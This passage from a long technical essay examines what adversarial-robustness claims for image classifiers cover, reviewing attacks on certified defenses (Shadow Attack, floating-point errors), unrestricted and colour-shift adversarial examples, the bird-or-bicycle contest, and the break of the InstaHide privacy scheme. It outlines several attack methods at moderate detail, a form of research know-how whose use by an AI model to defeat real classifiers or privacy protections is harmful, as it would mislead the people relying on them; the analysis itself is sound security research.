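| CIFAR-10, L∞ adversarial training | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |

On MNIST, the defended network did worse than the undefended one, mostly because of shifts. With shifts alone, the defended network scored 34% and the undefended one 90%, while with rotations alone both scored a little over 70%. On CIFAR-10, the defended network did slightly better in the worst case, so L∞ training gives little protection against rotations and shifts but does not always make them more dangerous.

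Rotating a picture pushes its corners out of the frame, which leaves the model with less information. To check whether this loss explained the drop in accuracy, Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view and trained new networks on the bordered images. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy still fell to 6.6%.

A stronger objection is that people can easily see a 30-degree tilt. The larger rotations are therefore evidence against the L∞ ball only if it was meant to represent changes that don't change the correct label, a much larger set than the changes people wouldn't notice. A defender who raises this objection has to say which set the ball was meant to represent, and the convention that Engstrom and colleagues describe, "visually similar", could mean either.

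Gradient-based attacks again made a network look more robust than it was. The L∞-trained MNIST network kept 81% accuracy against an attack that followed the gradient with respect to angle and shift, 51% against ten random combinations per image, and 1.2% against all 775 combinations. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the model's error against angle and shift and found many small peaks and flat stretches where a gradient search gets stuck.

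Rotations and shifts are not especially hard to defend against if a defense is designed for them. Engstrom and colleagues retrained networks on the worst of ten random transformations of each image. Accuracy under the full search rose to 98% on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10, and to 82% on CIFAR-10 when the model also took a vote over several randomly transformed copies of its input. These results suit a defender who treats the ball as a definition, because that defender could respond to an attack outside the claim by adding that kind of change to the next claim.

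### One network against several kinds of change

Extending a robustness claim to more kinds of change is hard because robustness to one kind can reduce robustness to another. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for an artificial task in which the label y is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y most of the time, and d weak features, each a random number with mean yη and variance 1. A single weak feature is nearly useless for predicting y, but with 10,000 of them and η = 0.03, the sign of their sum gives the right label 99.9% of the time.

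An L∞ attacker with a budget of 2η can shift every weak feature's mean from yη to −yη. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature. After the L∞ attack, an input labelled +1 usually has a strong feature of +1, and its weak features have mean −η. An input labelled −1 has the same distribution after the L1 attack. Because the correct labels are opposite, the more often a classifier is right on one input, the more often it is wrong on the other. Its average error over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

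Tramèr and Boneh prove a nearly identical result for L∞ noise combined with rotations and shifts. They say their artificial data are much simpler than real images, so the proofs don't show that the same conflict is unavoidable in practice.

Their experiments suggest that a milder version of this conflict occurs. They trained networks on whichever of two attacks was worse for each image, and tested them against an attacker who could also choose between the two. If there were no conflict, one network could match specialists trained on each attack alone, and its accuracy could be as high as the weaker specialist's.

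| Data and attacks | Weaker specialist | One network, attacker picks either | One network, attacker mixes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ and rotation with shift | 91.4% | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and rotation with shift | 71.0% | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and L1 | 66.2% | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Covering both lowers accuracy by five to eight percentage points here. The worst case was MNIST with L∞, L2 and L1 together, where a single network reached only about 50% accuracy. It had learned the same threshold as before to resist L∞ changes, and this again hid its weakness to L2 and L1 changes from the gradient-based attacks used in training.

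The last column is more of a problem for widening a claim by listing changes. In a mixed attack, the attacker uses part of the allowance on rotation and the rest on noise, which lowers accuracy on MNIST by another 21 points. A defender who had claimed robustness to noise or rotation could correctly say that the mixture was in neither set. Mixing L∞ and L1 noise adds much less, and Tramèr and Boneh prove that it adds nothing for a linear classifier.

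Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested defenses on kinds of change the defenses had not been trained against. Their six attacks are L1 noise, elastic warping, changes made in the compressed JPEG format, and artificial fog, snow and striped texture, all adjusted to fool the model. For each attack, they score a network by adding up its accuracy at six strengths and expressing the total as a percentage of what training against that attack can achieve.

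They trained networks on 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and obtained these scores, with ε on a scale from 0 to 255:

| L∞ bound in training | none | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score against L∞ attacks | 7.3 | 46.4 | 72.1 | 82.6 | 89.1 | 88.1 |
| Mean score against the six other attacks | 14.0 | 30.7 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 37.5 | 31.8 |

The second row is fairly good evidence that the L∞ ball has some value as a stand-in, since every defended network did at least twice as well as the undefended one on attacks it had not been trained on. But beyond a bound of about 8, further training improved the score that researchers usually report and reduced robustness to everything else in the test. L2 training did better, with a best mean of 50.7, but that is still only half of what networks trained for each attack achieve.

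### Replacing the norm with a perceptual distance

Instead of listing changes, a defender could measure distance in a way that is closer to human judgement. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried this with a measure called LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). It passes both images through a neural network and compares the activity they produce in the network's layers. If φ(x) is the normalized list of these activations, the distance is

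d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

The ball around x is then every image within ε of it by this measure.

To check the measure against human perception, they showed people an original image and an attacked one for a second each, with a short blank in between, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on seven kinds of attack at three strengths. The share of people who noticed a difference correlated at 0.94 with the average LPIPS distance, much more closely than with L2. But this correlation is between averages for each attack and strength, so it doesn't show that the distance is right for a particular image, and attackers can search for images where it is wrong.

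Laidlaw and colleagues then trained networks on attacks within this wider ball and tested them on five attacks they had left out of training: L∞ and L2 noise, JPEG changes, warping and recolouring. On 100 classes from ImageNet, their best network classified 32.5% of images correctly under all five, compared with 12.3% for a network trained on L2 attacks and 0.5% for one trained on L∞ attacks. Against L∞ attacks alone, their network did worse than the L∞-trained one, scoring 45.0% rather than 55.7%. On CIFAR-10 this drop was larger, from 49.0% to about 30%.

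Under the strongest attack tested within the perceptual ball, no network kept more than 2.4% accuracy on the ImageNet classes or 9.8% on CIFAR-10. Perceptual training is useful for making a network hold up better against a variety of attacks, but a defender who claims robustness within the perceptual ball has hardly any to report. This may be part of the appeal of lp-balls, which are small enough for networks to do well in.

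A perceptual threat model also excludes some changes. Laidlaw and colleagues deliberately leave out visible stickers because they want to cover only changes that people miss. A sticker that fooled the model without changing the image's correct label would therefore renew the dispute over whether such an attack breaks the defense.

### True certificates on wrong labels

The two readings of the ball differ most for a certified defense, because any failure the attacker finds must lie outside the certified ball unless the proof or the code contains an error.

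A common certified defense is randomized smoothing, which makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and returns the label that the underlying network gives most often. If nearly all the noisy copies agree, the input must be some distance from any image with a different label. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, give the certified L2 radius as

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

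where σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ and p₂ are cautious estimates of the shares of copies that receive the first and second most common labels, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.50, a split of 83% to 17% gives a radius of about 0.48, and a split of 90% to 10% gives 0.64.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, looked for altered images that such a system would label wrongly and also certify with a large radius. Their Shadow Attack maximizes

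L(x + δ) − λ_c C(δ) − λ_tv TV(δ) − λ_s Dissim(δ)

The first term rewards a confident wrong answer. For randomized smoothing, it is highest when the noisy copies of x + δ all receive the same wrong label, and the attacker tries various wrong labels and keeps the best result. The other three terms are penalties, each with its own weight λ:

- C(δ) measures the average change in each colour channel, and stops the whole image from becoming much lighter, darker or differently tinted.
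- TV(δ), the total variation, adds up the differences between the changes to neighbouring pixels, and keeps the alteration smooth.
- Dissim(δ) measures how differently the red, green and blue channels change, and keeps the alteration close to a plain lightening or darkening.

Unlike an ordinary attack, this one sets no limit on ‖δ‖. The penalties favour soft patches of light and shade, which can cover most of an image and add up to a large change in an lp norm without being conspicuous. The attack needs such large changes because it has to move the image well past the boundary between two labels. If the image were only just past the boundary, the classifier would give its noisy copies a mix of labels, and the image would get a small certified radius or no certificate.

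Ghiasi and colleagues report these mean certified radii:

| Data and noise | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

They write that attacked images get larger radii on average than natural ones. That is true of every CIFAR-10 row, but on ImageNet the attacked images get much smaller radii at the two higher noise levels. To save computation, they tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels for each ImageNet image, which may account for some of the difference. A wrong label with a radius of 0.38 is still certified, but a system that trusted only unusually large radii would catch more of these images.

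The attack also worked on CROWN-IBP, which certifies predictions against L∞ changes by calculating how much a small change to the input could alter the values in each layer. For the smaller CIFAR-10 networks at a bound of 8/255, the defense correctly labelled and certified 28% of natural images on average, and wrongly labelled but still certified 33% of attacked ones. The results at 2/255 are harder to interpret, because the attack's success rate is roughly 15% in the text but around 50% as implied by the table.

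None of this contradicts a certificate, as Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge. The certificate guarantees only that the model gives the same label to every image within the certified radius of the attacked image. That label may still be wrong, and the original may lie outside the radius.

In one example, the natural image has a certified radius of 0.13 and the altered image, with its wrong label, has a radius of 0.24. Both certificates can be true only if the balls around the two images do not overlap, since an image in both would need two labels. The attack must therefore have changed the image by at least 0.37 in L2. This is a small distance, equivalent to changing one colour value in a single pixel by 0.37.

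The Shadow Attack broke an inference that people might draw from a certificate, that a certified label is safe. Suppose a company accepts certified labels automatically and sends everything else to a human reviewer. An attacker who can make Shadow Attack images would get wrong labels accepted without review. The proof would not be faulty, but the company could complain if someone had sold it the certificate as a sign that nobody had tampered with the image.

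The defense's certified accuracy is also unaffected, since the attack changes neither the original test images nor the certified balls around them. The title "Breaking certified defenses" is therefore misleading if the defense claims robustness only within the ball. The paper is more persuasive as a criticism of using the ball to represent subtle changes, although it relies on sample images to show that its own changes are subtle.

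Cullen and colleagues worry about how researchers present certificates to non-experts, because a certificate cannot be used to tell a clean input from an adversarial one. They also show that publishing certificates can help an attacker. Since every image within the certified radius has the same label, the attacker can skip that region and take a larger step. After finding a wrongly labelled image, the attacker can use its certificate to move back towards the original, because every step within the new radius keeps the wrong label. They report that their attack found the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. They recommend keeping certificates secret.

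This attack measures its changes in the same norm as the certificate, so a defender can't object to the kind of change. The defender can only reply that the change was larger than the certified radius, which is true by construction. Such attacks help show how cautious a certificate is, since the smallest successful change is an upper limit on the radius that anyone could have certified.

### Errors inside the certified radius

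Attacks that exploit floating-point arithmetic are different because they violate the guarantee within the radius it covers. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round the result of each operation. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. A proof that treats the network's arithmetic as exact may therefore describe a slightly different function from the one the computer runs.

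The difference is usually tiny, but it can decide the label when two labels have almost equal scores. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard used such errors to find images that changed the network's answer even though a verifier had marked them safe. The change stayed within the declared size in the declared norm, so neither of the objections defenders raise against the Shadow Attack applies.

A defender could still say that the theorem concerns the network in exact arithmetic, and that Jia and Rinard attacked its implementation. The theorem would then stand, but it would not cover the software people run, which is what most users would take a certificate to be about. The defender can fix this by including rounding in the proof, which makes the calculation harder and may reduce the certified radius. Unlike the Shadow Attack, the floating-point attack therefore exposes an error that the defender can correct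 without changing the threat model.

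## Unrestricted and semantic adversarial examples

Every attack described so far has started from an image with a known label. An attacker could also submit an entirely new image, just as someone could put up a new stop sign instead of putting stickers on an old one. A defender then can't object that the change was too large or of the wrong kind, because there is no original to compare the image with.

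Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, define this case alongside the usual one. Write f(x) for the model's label, o(x) for the label people give, and O for the set of images that look realistic to people. An image x in O is a perturbation-based adversarial example if some test image x′ satisfies

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x)

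It is an unrestricted adversarial example if

f(x) ≠ o(x)

The first definition includes the second, so every perturbation-based adversarial example is also an unrestricted one.

Of the five conditions for an in-scope break, those on the size and kind of change don't apply to unrestricted adversarial examples, but the condition on the label is much harder to meet. An attacker who makes a small change to a test image can usually keep that image's label, although the MNIST experiments showed that the label can be wrong even when the change stays within the allowed norm ball. When there is no original image, people have to look at the attacker's image and agree on what it shows.

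*Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) defines a semantic adversarial example as a changed image x* that people label the same way as the original x but the model labels differently. The definition keeps the original image but sets no limit on how far x* can be from it.

A defender who claimed robustness to unrestricted adversarial examples would be saying that f(x) = o(x) for every x in O, meaning the model correctly classifies every picture people recognise. A single misclassified test image would refute this claim. Hosseini and Poovendran accept this and describe such images as adversarial examples with zero perturbation.

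*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) estimates that far fewer than one in 10^4,000 of all possible ImageNet-sized images lie within 16/255 of a test image, so the usual robustness claim leaves out almost all of them. This omission matters less than the figure suggests, because nearly all possible images are coloured static, which people couldn't label either.

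### Shifting the colours

Hosseini and Poovendran describe each pixel by its hue (its position on the colour wheel), its saturation (how colourful it is) and its value, which is the largest of its red, green and blue amounts. All three run from 0 to 1. Their attack changes the first two and leaves the value alone:

1. Draw a hue shift at random from the whole colour wheel.
2. Draw a saturation shift at random from a range that starts at zero and widens a little with each attempt.
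3. Apply the same two shifts to every pixel, wrapping hue around the wheel and cutting saturation off at 0 and 1.
4. Stop if the model's label changes. Otherwise try again, up to 1,000 times.

A hue shift of one third turns a dull red pixel, with red, green and blue amounts of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, into a dull green one with amounts of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4. The pixel's value is still 0.8, but its red and green amounts have each changed by 0.4, about 13 times the usual CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255.

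| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy on test images | Accuracy under colour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ordinary training | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Mądry and colleagues, L∞ adversarial training | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16, trained on colour-shifted images too | 89.9% | 69.1% |

Hosseini and Poovendran report no human labels for the shifted images, relying instead on a finding from psychology that people name objects by shape more than by colour. This assumption is reasonable for CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles, but it would fail for traffic lights, where a shift from red to green changes the correct label. Keeping the value fixed also doesn't keep the apparent brightness fixed. Pure yellow and pure blue both have a value of 1, but yellow looks much brighter, so a blue bird on a white background becomes harder to make out when the shift turns it yellow.

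### Generating images from scratch

Song and colleagues avoid the need for an original by training a generator g, a network that turns a list of random numbers z and a label into an image with that label. To get a picture that people read as a 3 and the model reads as a 5, they draw a random starting point z⁰ and then adjust z to minimize

−log f(5 | g(z, 3)) + λ₁·D(z, z⁰) − λ₂·log c(3 | g(z, 3))

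Here f(5 | ·) is the attacked model's confidence that the image is a 5, so the first term rewards the wrong answer. D penalizes moving any entry of z more than a small amount from z⁰, which stops the search from finding the same picture every time. A second classifier, c, is trained along with the generator, and the last term rewards images that c still classifies as a 3. In the MNIST experiments λ₂ was zero, so only the generator kept the image looking like a 3. If the search fails, it starts again from a new z⁰.

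Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then labelled each image, with an "N/A" option for unrecognisable ones, and the majority vote became the image's label. On ordinary MNIST digits, this label was correct 99.6% of the time.

Song and colleagues attacked two certified MNIST defenses with 10,000 images each. The certificates guaranteed that changes of at most 0.1 per pixel could fool the models on no more than 35% and 5.8% of images, but the attack succeeded 86.6% and 88.8% of the time. They note that these results do not break either defense, because the attack uses a different threat model.

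Song and colleagues kept only images that had already fooled the model, so these success rates are the shares of those images that raters labeled as the intended digit. They don't show how hard it was to find such images, or that the second defense is weaker than the first. The rates were much lower for the digit 1, at 48.3% and 57.3%, presumably because many of the generated "ones" that a classifier doesn't label as 1 don't look like a 1 to people either.

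The success rate against adversarially trained networks was 85.2% on MNIST, 84.2% on photographs of house numbers and 91.1% on celebrity faces classified as male or female.

A majority vote hides much disagreement. All five workers gave the same label to only about half of the adversarial images, depending on the dataset. A defender could fairly ask why a model should lose points for not giving the majority label when one or two of the five workers also rejected it or were unsure. For generated faces, the label rests entirely on the vote, because there is no real person whose sex could be checked.

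The label people give an image also depends on how they view it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) cites an experiment in which altered images misled people who had limited time to look at them. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares people with 17 robust models on images designed to make other models disagree. On average, two people gave the same answer 81.3% of the time, and a model and a person 67.3% of the time. People agreed with each other more than with the models, but they still disagreed often enough that a single rater's label is a poor substitute for o(x) on images like these.

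### Attacks that use diffusion models

Newer attacks use diffusion models, which produce an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. In *ScoreAdv* (2025), the attacker shifts the image slightly after each step so that the attacked model assigns a higher probability to a chosen wrong label. Other attacks convert a photograph into the diffusion model's compressed representation, alter that representation and convert it back into an image.

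Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested three diffusion attacks and three colour attacks on an adversarially trained ImageNet network. A total of 346 people each rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Five of the six attacks were:

| Attack | What should preserve the label | Fooled the network | Mean rating, real | Mean rating, altered |
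|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour shift (Hosseini and Poovendran) | Fixed value | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 |
| Natural Color Fool | Realistic colours for each region | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 |
| DiffAttack | The diffusion model's attention maps, which hold the layout in place | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 |
| AdvPP | A second model, trained on changes that keep the meaning | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 |
| ACA | Staying among images the diffusion model finds natural | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 |

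The attacks have built-in preserving mechanisms, but their developers check less consistently whether these work. According to Fazlija and colleagues, the developers of AdvPP used human raters, while those of DiffAttack and ACA relied on automated measures of image quality. Such measures don't test whether the label survived, and they are also poor measures of realism. Taken together, the measures Fazlija and colleagues tried ranked Natural Color Fool best of the six attacks, but people found it the least convincing.

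Fazlija and colleagues also use a narrower definition of an unrestricted adversarial example, in which the image must keep its label and look at most 0.2 points more modified than real photographs on their scale. The smallest gap they measured was 1.1 points, so none of the six attacks qualifies. This counts against papers that called their images imperceptible, but not against a break in the sense of Song and colleagues, whose definition allows visible changes that leave the label intact, such as odd colours on a stop sign.

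Raters in the study judged only how modified the images looked, not what they showed, so the results can't establish how many images still matched their original labels. The doubt is greatest for ACA, whose images, according to Fazlija and colleagues, only vaguely resemble the originals and tend to show the main object abstractly.

*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) reports checking the label with a clinician, whose diagnosis stayed the same in 95.9% of the cases evaluated, while the attack badly degraded the classifier. Adversarial training helped, but the best score was 0.54, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. A clinician is the right judge for medical images, since most people could not say what an X-ray shows before or after the attack.

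### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown and colleagues proposed a contest whose rules would settle almost everything defenders and attackers usually argue about. Defenders would submit a model that distinguishes birds from bicycles. Attackers would receive the model's weights and code and could submit any picture. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) gives as examples photographs the attacker has taken, 3D renderings, composites and the output of generative models.

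At least three people would judge whether each picture contained a bird anywhere and whether it contained a bicycle anywhere, answering yes or no to each question, either "definitely" or as a best guess. "Definitely yes" also meant being confident that no other judge would guess "no". A picture was eligible only if every judge answered "definitely yes" for one object and "definitely no" for the other. The object had to fill at least half the picture, with no part cut off or hidden. It also had to be a real object, not a painting or a toy, though photorealistic renderings were allowed.

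The model could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". For every eligible x, the defender's claim was therefore

f(x) = o(x) or f(x) = abstain

This is much easier to satisfy than f(x) = o(x), since a model can abstain when uncertain. To rule out a model that always abstains, the organisers required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures. A defender could still win with a model that answers only when a picture looks very typical. That would be a real achievement for a system that can pass doubtful cases to a person, but an attacker could make the model abstain at will, and this would not count against it in the contest.

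A defense would count as broken if it gave a confident wrong answer on even one eligible picture. The first defense to survive 90 days would win half the prize money, and the other half would go to attackers. Defenders could still dispute a break, but only over what the picture showed. If they thought it was ambiguous, they could appeal to a review board, which could ask more people or decide for itself.

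The organisers began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks: L∞ noise, L2 noise, and rotations with shifts. They expected to receive defenses that worked only against these attacks, and built one themselves to show how easy this was. Their defense added random noise to the input and rounded the model's confidence to 0 or 1, which stopped both noise attacks without making the model more robust.

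The contest's code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists the results, which exclude the 20% of pictures on which a model may abstain. An undefended network scored 1.6% against the L∞ attack and 4.0% against the L2 attack. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% on every test. In April 2020, the organisers wrote that they were checking this entry and preparing to launch the full contest, which seems never to have started. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded in July 2024 that the repository last changed in September 2020, and the announcement still listed the launch as in preparation.

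We therefore don't know how often judges would have disagreed about attackers' pictures, how many appeals there would have been, or whether any model could have lasted 90 days.

### Hard cases

Suppose three of five people read a badly drawn digit as a 4 and the other two as a 9, and the model answers 9. The attack succeeds under the majority rule of Song and colleagues, but the picture is ineligible under a unanimity rule like the contest's. Unanimity is the better rule for settling a dispute, because it is hard to call an answer a blatant error when two people in five share it. But it gets stricter as the number of judges grows. If each judge wrongly hesitates over a clear picture 2% of the time, three judges will pass 94% of clear pictures and ten will pass 82%.

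Everyone may agree that a clear drawing shows a bird. If O includes drawings, a model that classifies it as a bicycle has made an unrestricted error, but the contest would reject the image because it is a drawing. Even an "unrestricted" threat model therefore has to define which pictures it covers, and a defender can dispute that definition much as they would dispute the choice of a norm.

A picture of a bird riding a bicycle has two correct labels. Brown and Olsson give it as an example of an image they would discard, and the judges' questions would exclude it automatically because the honest answer to both is "definitely yes". This is fair to the defender, who had to choose one label. But ordinary photographs often contain several objects, so a model limited to one label will still have to classify the kind of image that the contest excludes. Fazlija and colleagues dealt with the same problem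 by choosing 2,966 ImageNet photographs that each show exactly one of the dataset's objects.

The last case is an unaltered photograph of an unusual scene, such as a penguin swimming underwater, seen from below. Every judge says it is a bird, but the model classifies it as a bicycle. If the penguin is complete and large enough, the photograph breaks the defense under the contest's rules, even though the attacker may have found it by searching a photo library. It also meets Song and colleagues' definition, but not NIST's, which requires a modified sample. This difference seems to be a matter of what to call the picture, since the model makes the same mistake either way.

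### Ordinary error or attack

The photograph raises the defender's best objection, which is that every classifier makes some mistakes, and makes more of them on pictures unlike its training data. On this view, a critic who finds a few of these mistakes has rediscovered ordinary generalization error and learned nothing about the defense. Song and colleagues come close to agreeing, since they attribute both their own attack and perturbation-based attacks to covariate shift, meaning that test inputs come from a different distribution than training inputs.

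The attacker can reply that test error is an average over pictures that weren't chosen to cause errors. Suppose a model errs on one picture in a thousand. An attacker who tries 1,000 independent pictures has a 63% chance of finding an error, and one who tries 5,000 has a 99% chance. The attacker then needs to use only the picture that works. Since the contest gave attackers the model, they could have run these trials privately before submitting anything.

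The colour-shift experiment helps separate generalization error from the effect of the attacker's choice. A single random hue shift fooled the ordinary VGG16 network on a little over 14% of images, which is roughly its generalization error on recoloured pictures. When the attacker could choose from up to 1,000 shifts, the network's accuracy fell to 5.7%, so most of the drop came from that choice.

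Similar evidence suggests that the generated digits were difficult mainly for the network under attack, rather than hard to read in general. Song and colleagues took images that had fooled the adversarially trained MNIST network, kept those that people had labelled as the intended digit, and tested them on other networks. An ordinarily trained network of the same design labelled 95.1% of them correctly, and one of a different design labelled 92.7% correctly. Both score over 99% on normal test digits, so the images are somewhat harder than usual.

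The objection is sound if the defender claimed robustness only inside an lp-ball, but not if the defender claimed that the system is safe to use when people are trying to fool it, because they can exploit a generalization error as easily as any other error.

Finding one unrestricted adversarial example shows only that the model makes mistakes, which its test error already showed. To learn whether the defense helped, an attacker has to run the same search on a model without it. Hosseini and Poovendran's results allow a rough comparison, though the two networks also differ in design. On colour-shifted images, the adversarially trained network had 8.4% accuracy and the ordinary one 5.7%, so training against small changes gave almost no protection against colour shifts.

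## Defenders who narrow or change the claim after a break

Some defenders revise their claim, or the defense itself, after someone breaks the defense. They can point to a limit that the original paper stated, state a limit for the first time, add a component to the defense, or withdraw the claim. Objections to the size or kind of an attacker's change, or to its label, leave the original claim as it was.

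Readers can better judge these responses by checking whether the limit was in print before the break and whether a further attack could disprove the new claim.

If the limit was already published, the claim hasn't changed, and a critic only has to check that the limit covers the attack. *SymDNN* (2022), which describes a defense for small embedded devices, states two such limits. It reports modest robust accuracy against an attacker with full knowledge of the system (23% at an L∞ bound of 8/255 and 42% at 4/255), and it warns that the method is "not a future-proof adversarial defense". A white-box attack at 8/255 that left 25% accuracy would be consistent with the reported figures, while one that left 5% would show that they overstate the model's robustness. The warning wouldn't cover the second attack, because it doesn't identify which attacks will succeed.

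A defender who first states a limit after a break has to give up the original claim. The narrower claim may still be true, and it is worth considering if the defender specifies conditions that an attacker could meet, such as "the attacker sees only the gradients", rather than saying only that "the scheme offers moderate protection".

Adding a component to a broken defense produces a new defense. The break of the old one stands, and the old evaluation is not evidence that either defense is robust. The new defense needs its own tests under the original threat model and a description complete enough for others to attack it.

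When a defender withdraws a claim, there is no new claim to test, but it still matters whether readers can find the old one. Many defenders concede in private. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports that every group whose defense the attackers broke acknowledged that the attack worked, except for one that never answered. An acknowledgement by email doesn't change the published paper, so anyone who finds that paper later will still see the original accuracy figure.

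### How InstaHide encodes an image

InstaHide is a scheme for hiding training images, so it makes no claim about adversarial examples. But the 2020 dispute over it also centered on what the paper had claimed, and included most of the responses described above.

Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide*, consider several hospitals that want to train one network together without revealing their patients' scans. Each hospital encodes its images, and the network learns from the encoded versions. To encode an image x₁, the hospital:

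1. picks k − 1 other images at random, one from its own private set and the rest from a large public collection such as ImageNet;
2. draws k random weights that add up to 1, and forms the weighted average of the k images;
3. flips the sign of each pixel value with probability one half, having first rescaled the pixels so that they can be negative.

The result is

x̃ = σ ∘ (λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λₖxₖ)

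where the λs are the weights, σ is a list of random +1s and −1s, and ∘ multiplies pixel by pixel. The hospital mixes the labels of the private images with the same weights. It makes fresh random choices each time it encodes an image, which happens once in every pass through the data. According to Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, training on encoded images costs less than 6% in accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

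InstaHide randomly flips pixel signs because mixing alone is easy to undo, as the InstaHide paper showed. If you multiply two unrelated images pixel by pixel and add up the products, the total is close to zero, but it is noticeably larger for two mixtures that share an image. An attacker can therefore find the mixtures that share an image and average them, which makes the other images fade into the background. Random signs make the expected total zero whatever the mixtures contain.

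Random sign flips hide only the sign of each pixel value. A pixel value of −0.4 and one of 0.4 each come out as −0.4 or 0.4 with equal probability, so an observer still learns the 0.4. Flipping signs at random is therefore equivalent to publishing absolute values, as a footnote in the InstaHide paper acknowledges. *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place* (Carlini, 2020) illustrates this with a photograph of a cat, which looks like static when its signs are flipped at random but is still visible in the absolute values.

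InstaHide relies on the mixing and the signs together to protect an image. It argues that an attacker would have to work out which public images had been mixed in to decode the image, and conjectures that this search would take about N^(k−2) steps for a public collection of N images. With ten million public images and k = 6, that is 10^28 steps.

### The challenge and the two attacks

Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) also released a public challenge, about four months after they began presenting the scheme. They encoded each of 100 private images 50 times, mixing two private images with four public ones in every encoding, and invited people to recover the private images from the 5,000 results. Carlini and his collaborators recovered them the following week.

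Their main attack avoids the computationally intensive search because it never identifies the public images. The attackers trained a neural network on public data to detect whether two encodings contain the same private image, used its outputs to group the encodings, and then solved for the private images that best fit each group. Since every encoding contains two private images, each private image appears in about 100 encodings, mixed with different public images each time, so the attacker can average out the public images as noise. The InstaHide paper had described a similar attack against plain mixing, which used a sum of products instead of a trained network.

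On the challenge's leaderboard, the attack took two GPU hours and two CPU hours, after ten GPU hours of preparation. Carlini puts the price at less than $20. The leaderboard scores each recovered image by its structural similarity to the closer of the two private images, where 1 means identical. Two versions of the attack averaged 0.79 and 0.90. In November, the InstaHide team described the recovered images as vaguely correct, with unclear areas and shifted colours. By December, Carlini was calling them "extremely high fidelity reconstructions", though the attack may have improved in between.

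The other attack exploited how the challenge's code chose the signs. The code used an ordinary random number generator with about 4.3 billion possible starting values, and the attackers tried them all. This took 120 CPU hours, at a cost of around $4, and let them undo the sign flips exactly. The average similarity was 0.98. A note on the leaderboard attributes this result to a bug in the challenge, not to InstaHide itself. That seems right, since a secure generator would have prevented the attack. Publishing absolute values would also have prevented it, because there would be no signs to recover.

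### The authors' replies

InstaHide's authors called the main attack clever and impressive, but gave several reasons for doubting that it mattered in practice:

- A hospital could reveal fewer encodings. If it trained the network on public images first, it could finish with only ten passes through the private ones. The authors reached 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way, and said Carlini's team had conceded that the attack would probably fail there.
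- In federated learning, each participant keeps its images, encoded or not, and sends only gradients, which are the changes to the network that its data suggest. The attack needs the encodings themselves.
- Hours of work on powerful computers to recover 100 images was not yet cost-effective in the settings they had in mind.
- They had never intended InstaHide to match an encryption method like RSA, which protects much of the traffic on the internet.

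The reply about RSA is the weakest on both questions. Carlini writes that the paper never mentioned this limit and that the authors stated it only after the break. The current version includes the limit but also cites the attack, so it can't show that the limit came first. The limit also doesn't define what would count as a break, since a scheme could be a billion times weaker than RSA and still cost far more than $20 to break.

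The reply about cost is better than Carlini allows. He compares the $20 with the $250,000 machine that first broke DES, an older encryption standard. But the challenge used only 100 images, and according to the leaderboard, the attack's running time grows with the cube of the number of encodings. Encoding each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images 50 times would produce 500 times as many encodings as the challenge, so a cubic step would need 125 million times as much work. This is a worst case, and someone may find a faster way to sort the encodings. Still, the challenge doesn't show that the attack is cheap at realistic sizes. In the current version of the paper, the goal is to protect "a large training dataset", which would exclude the challenge, but without a number for "large", nobody can tell when an attack has met the condition.

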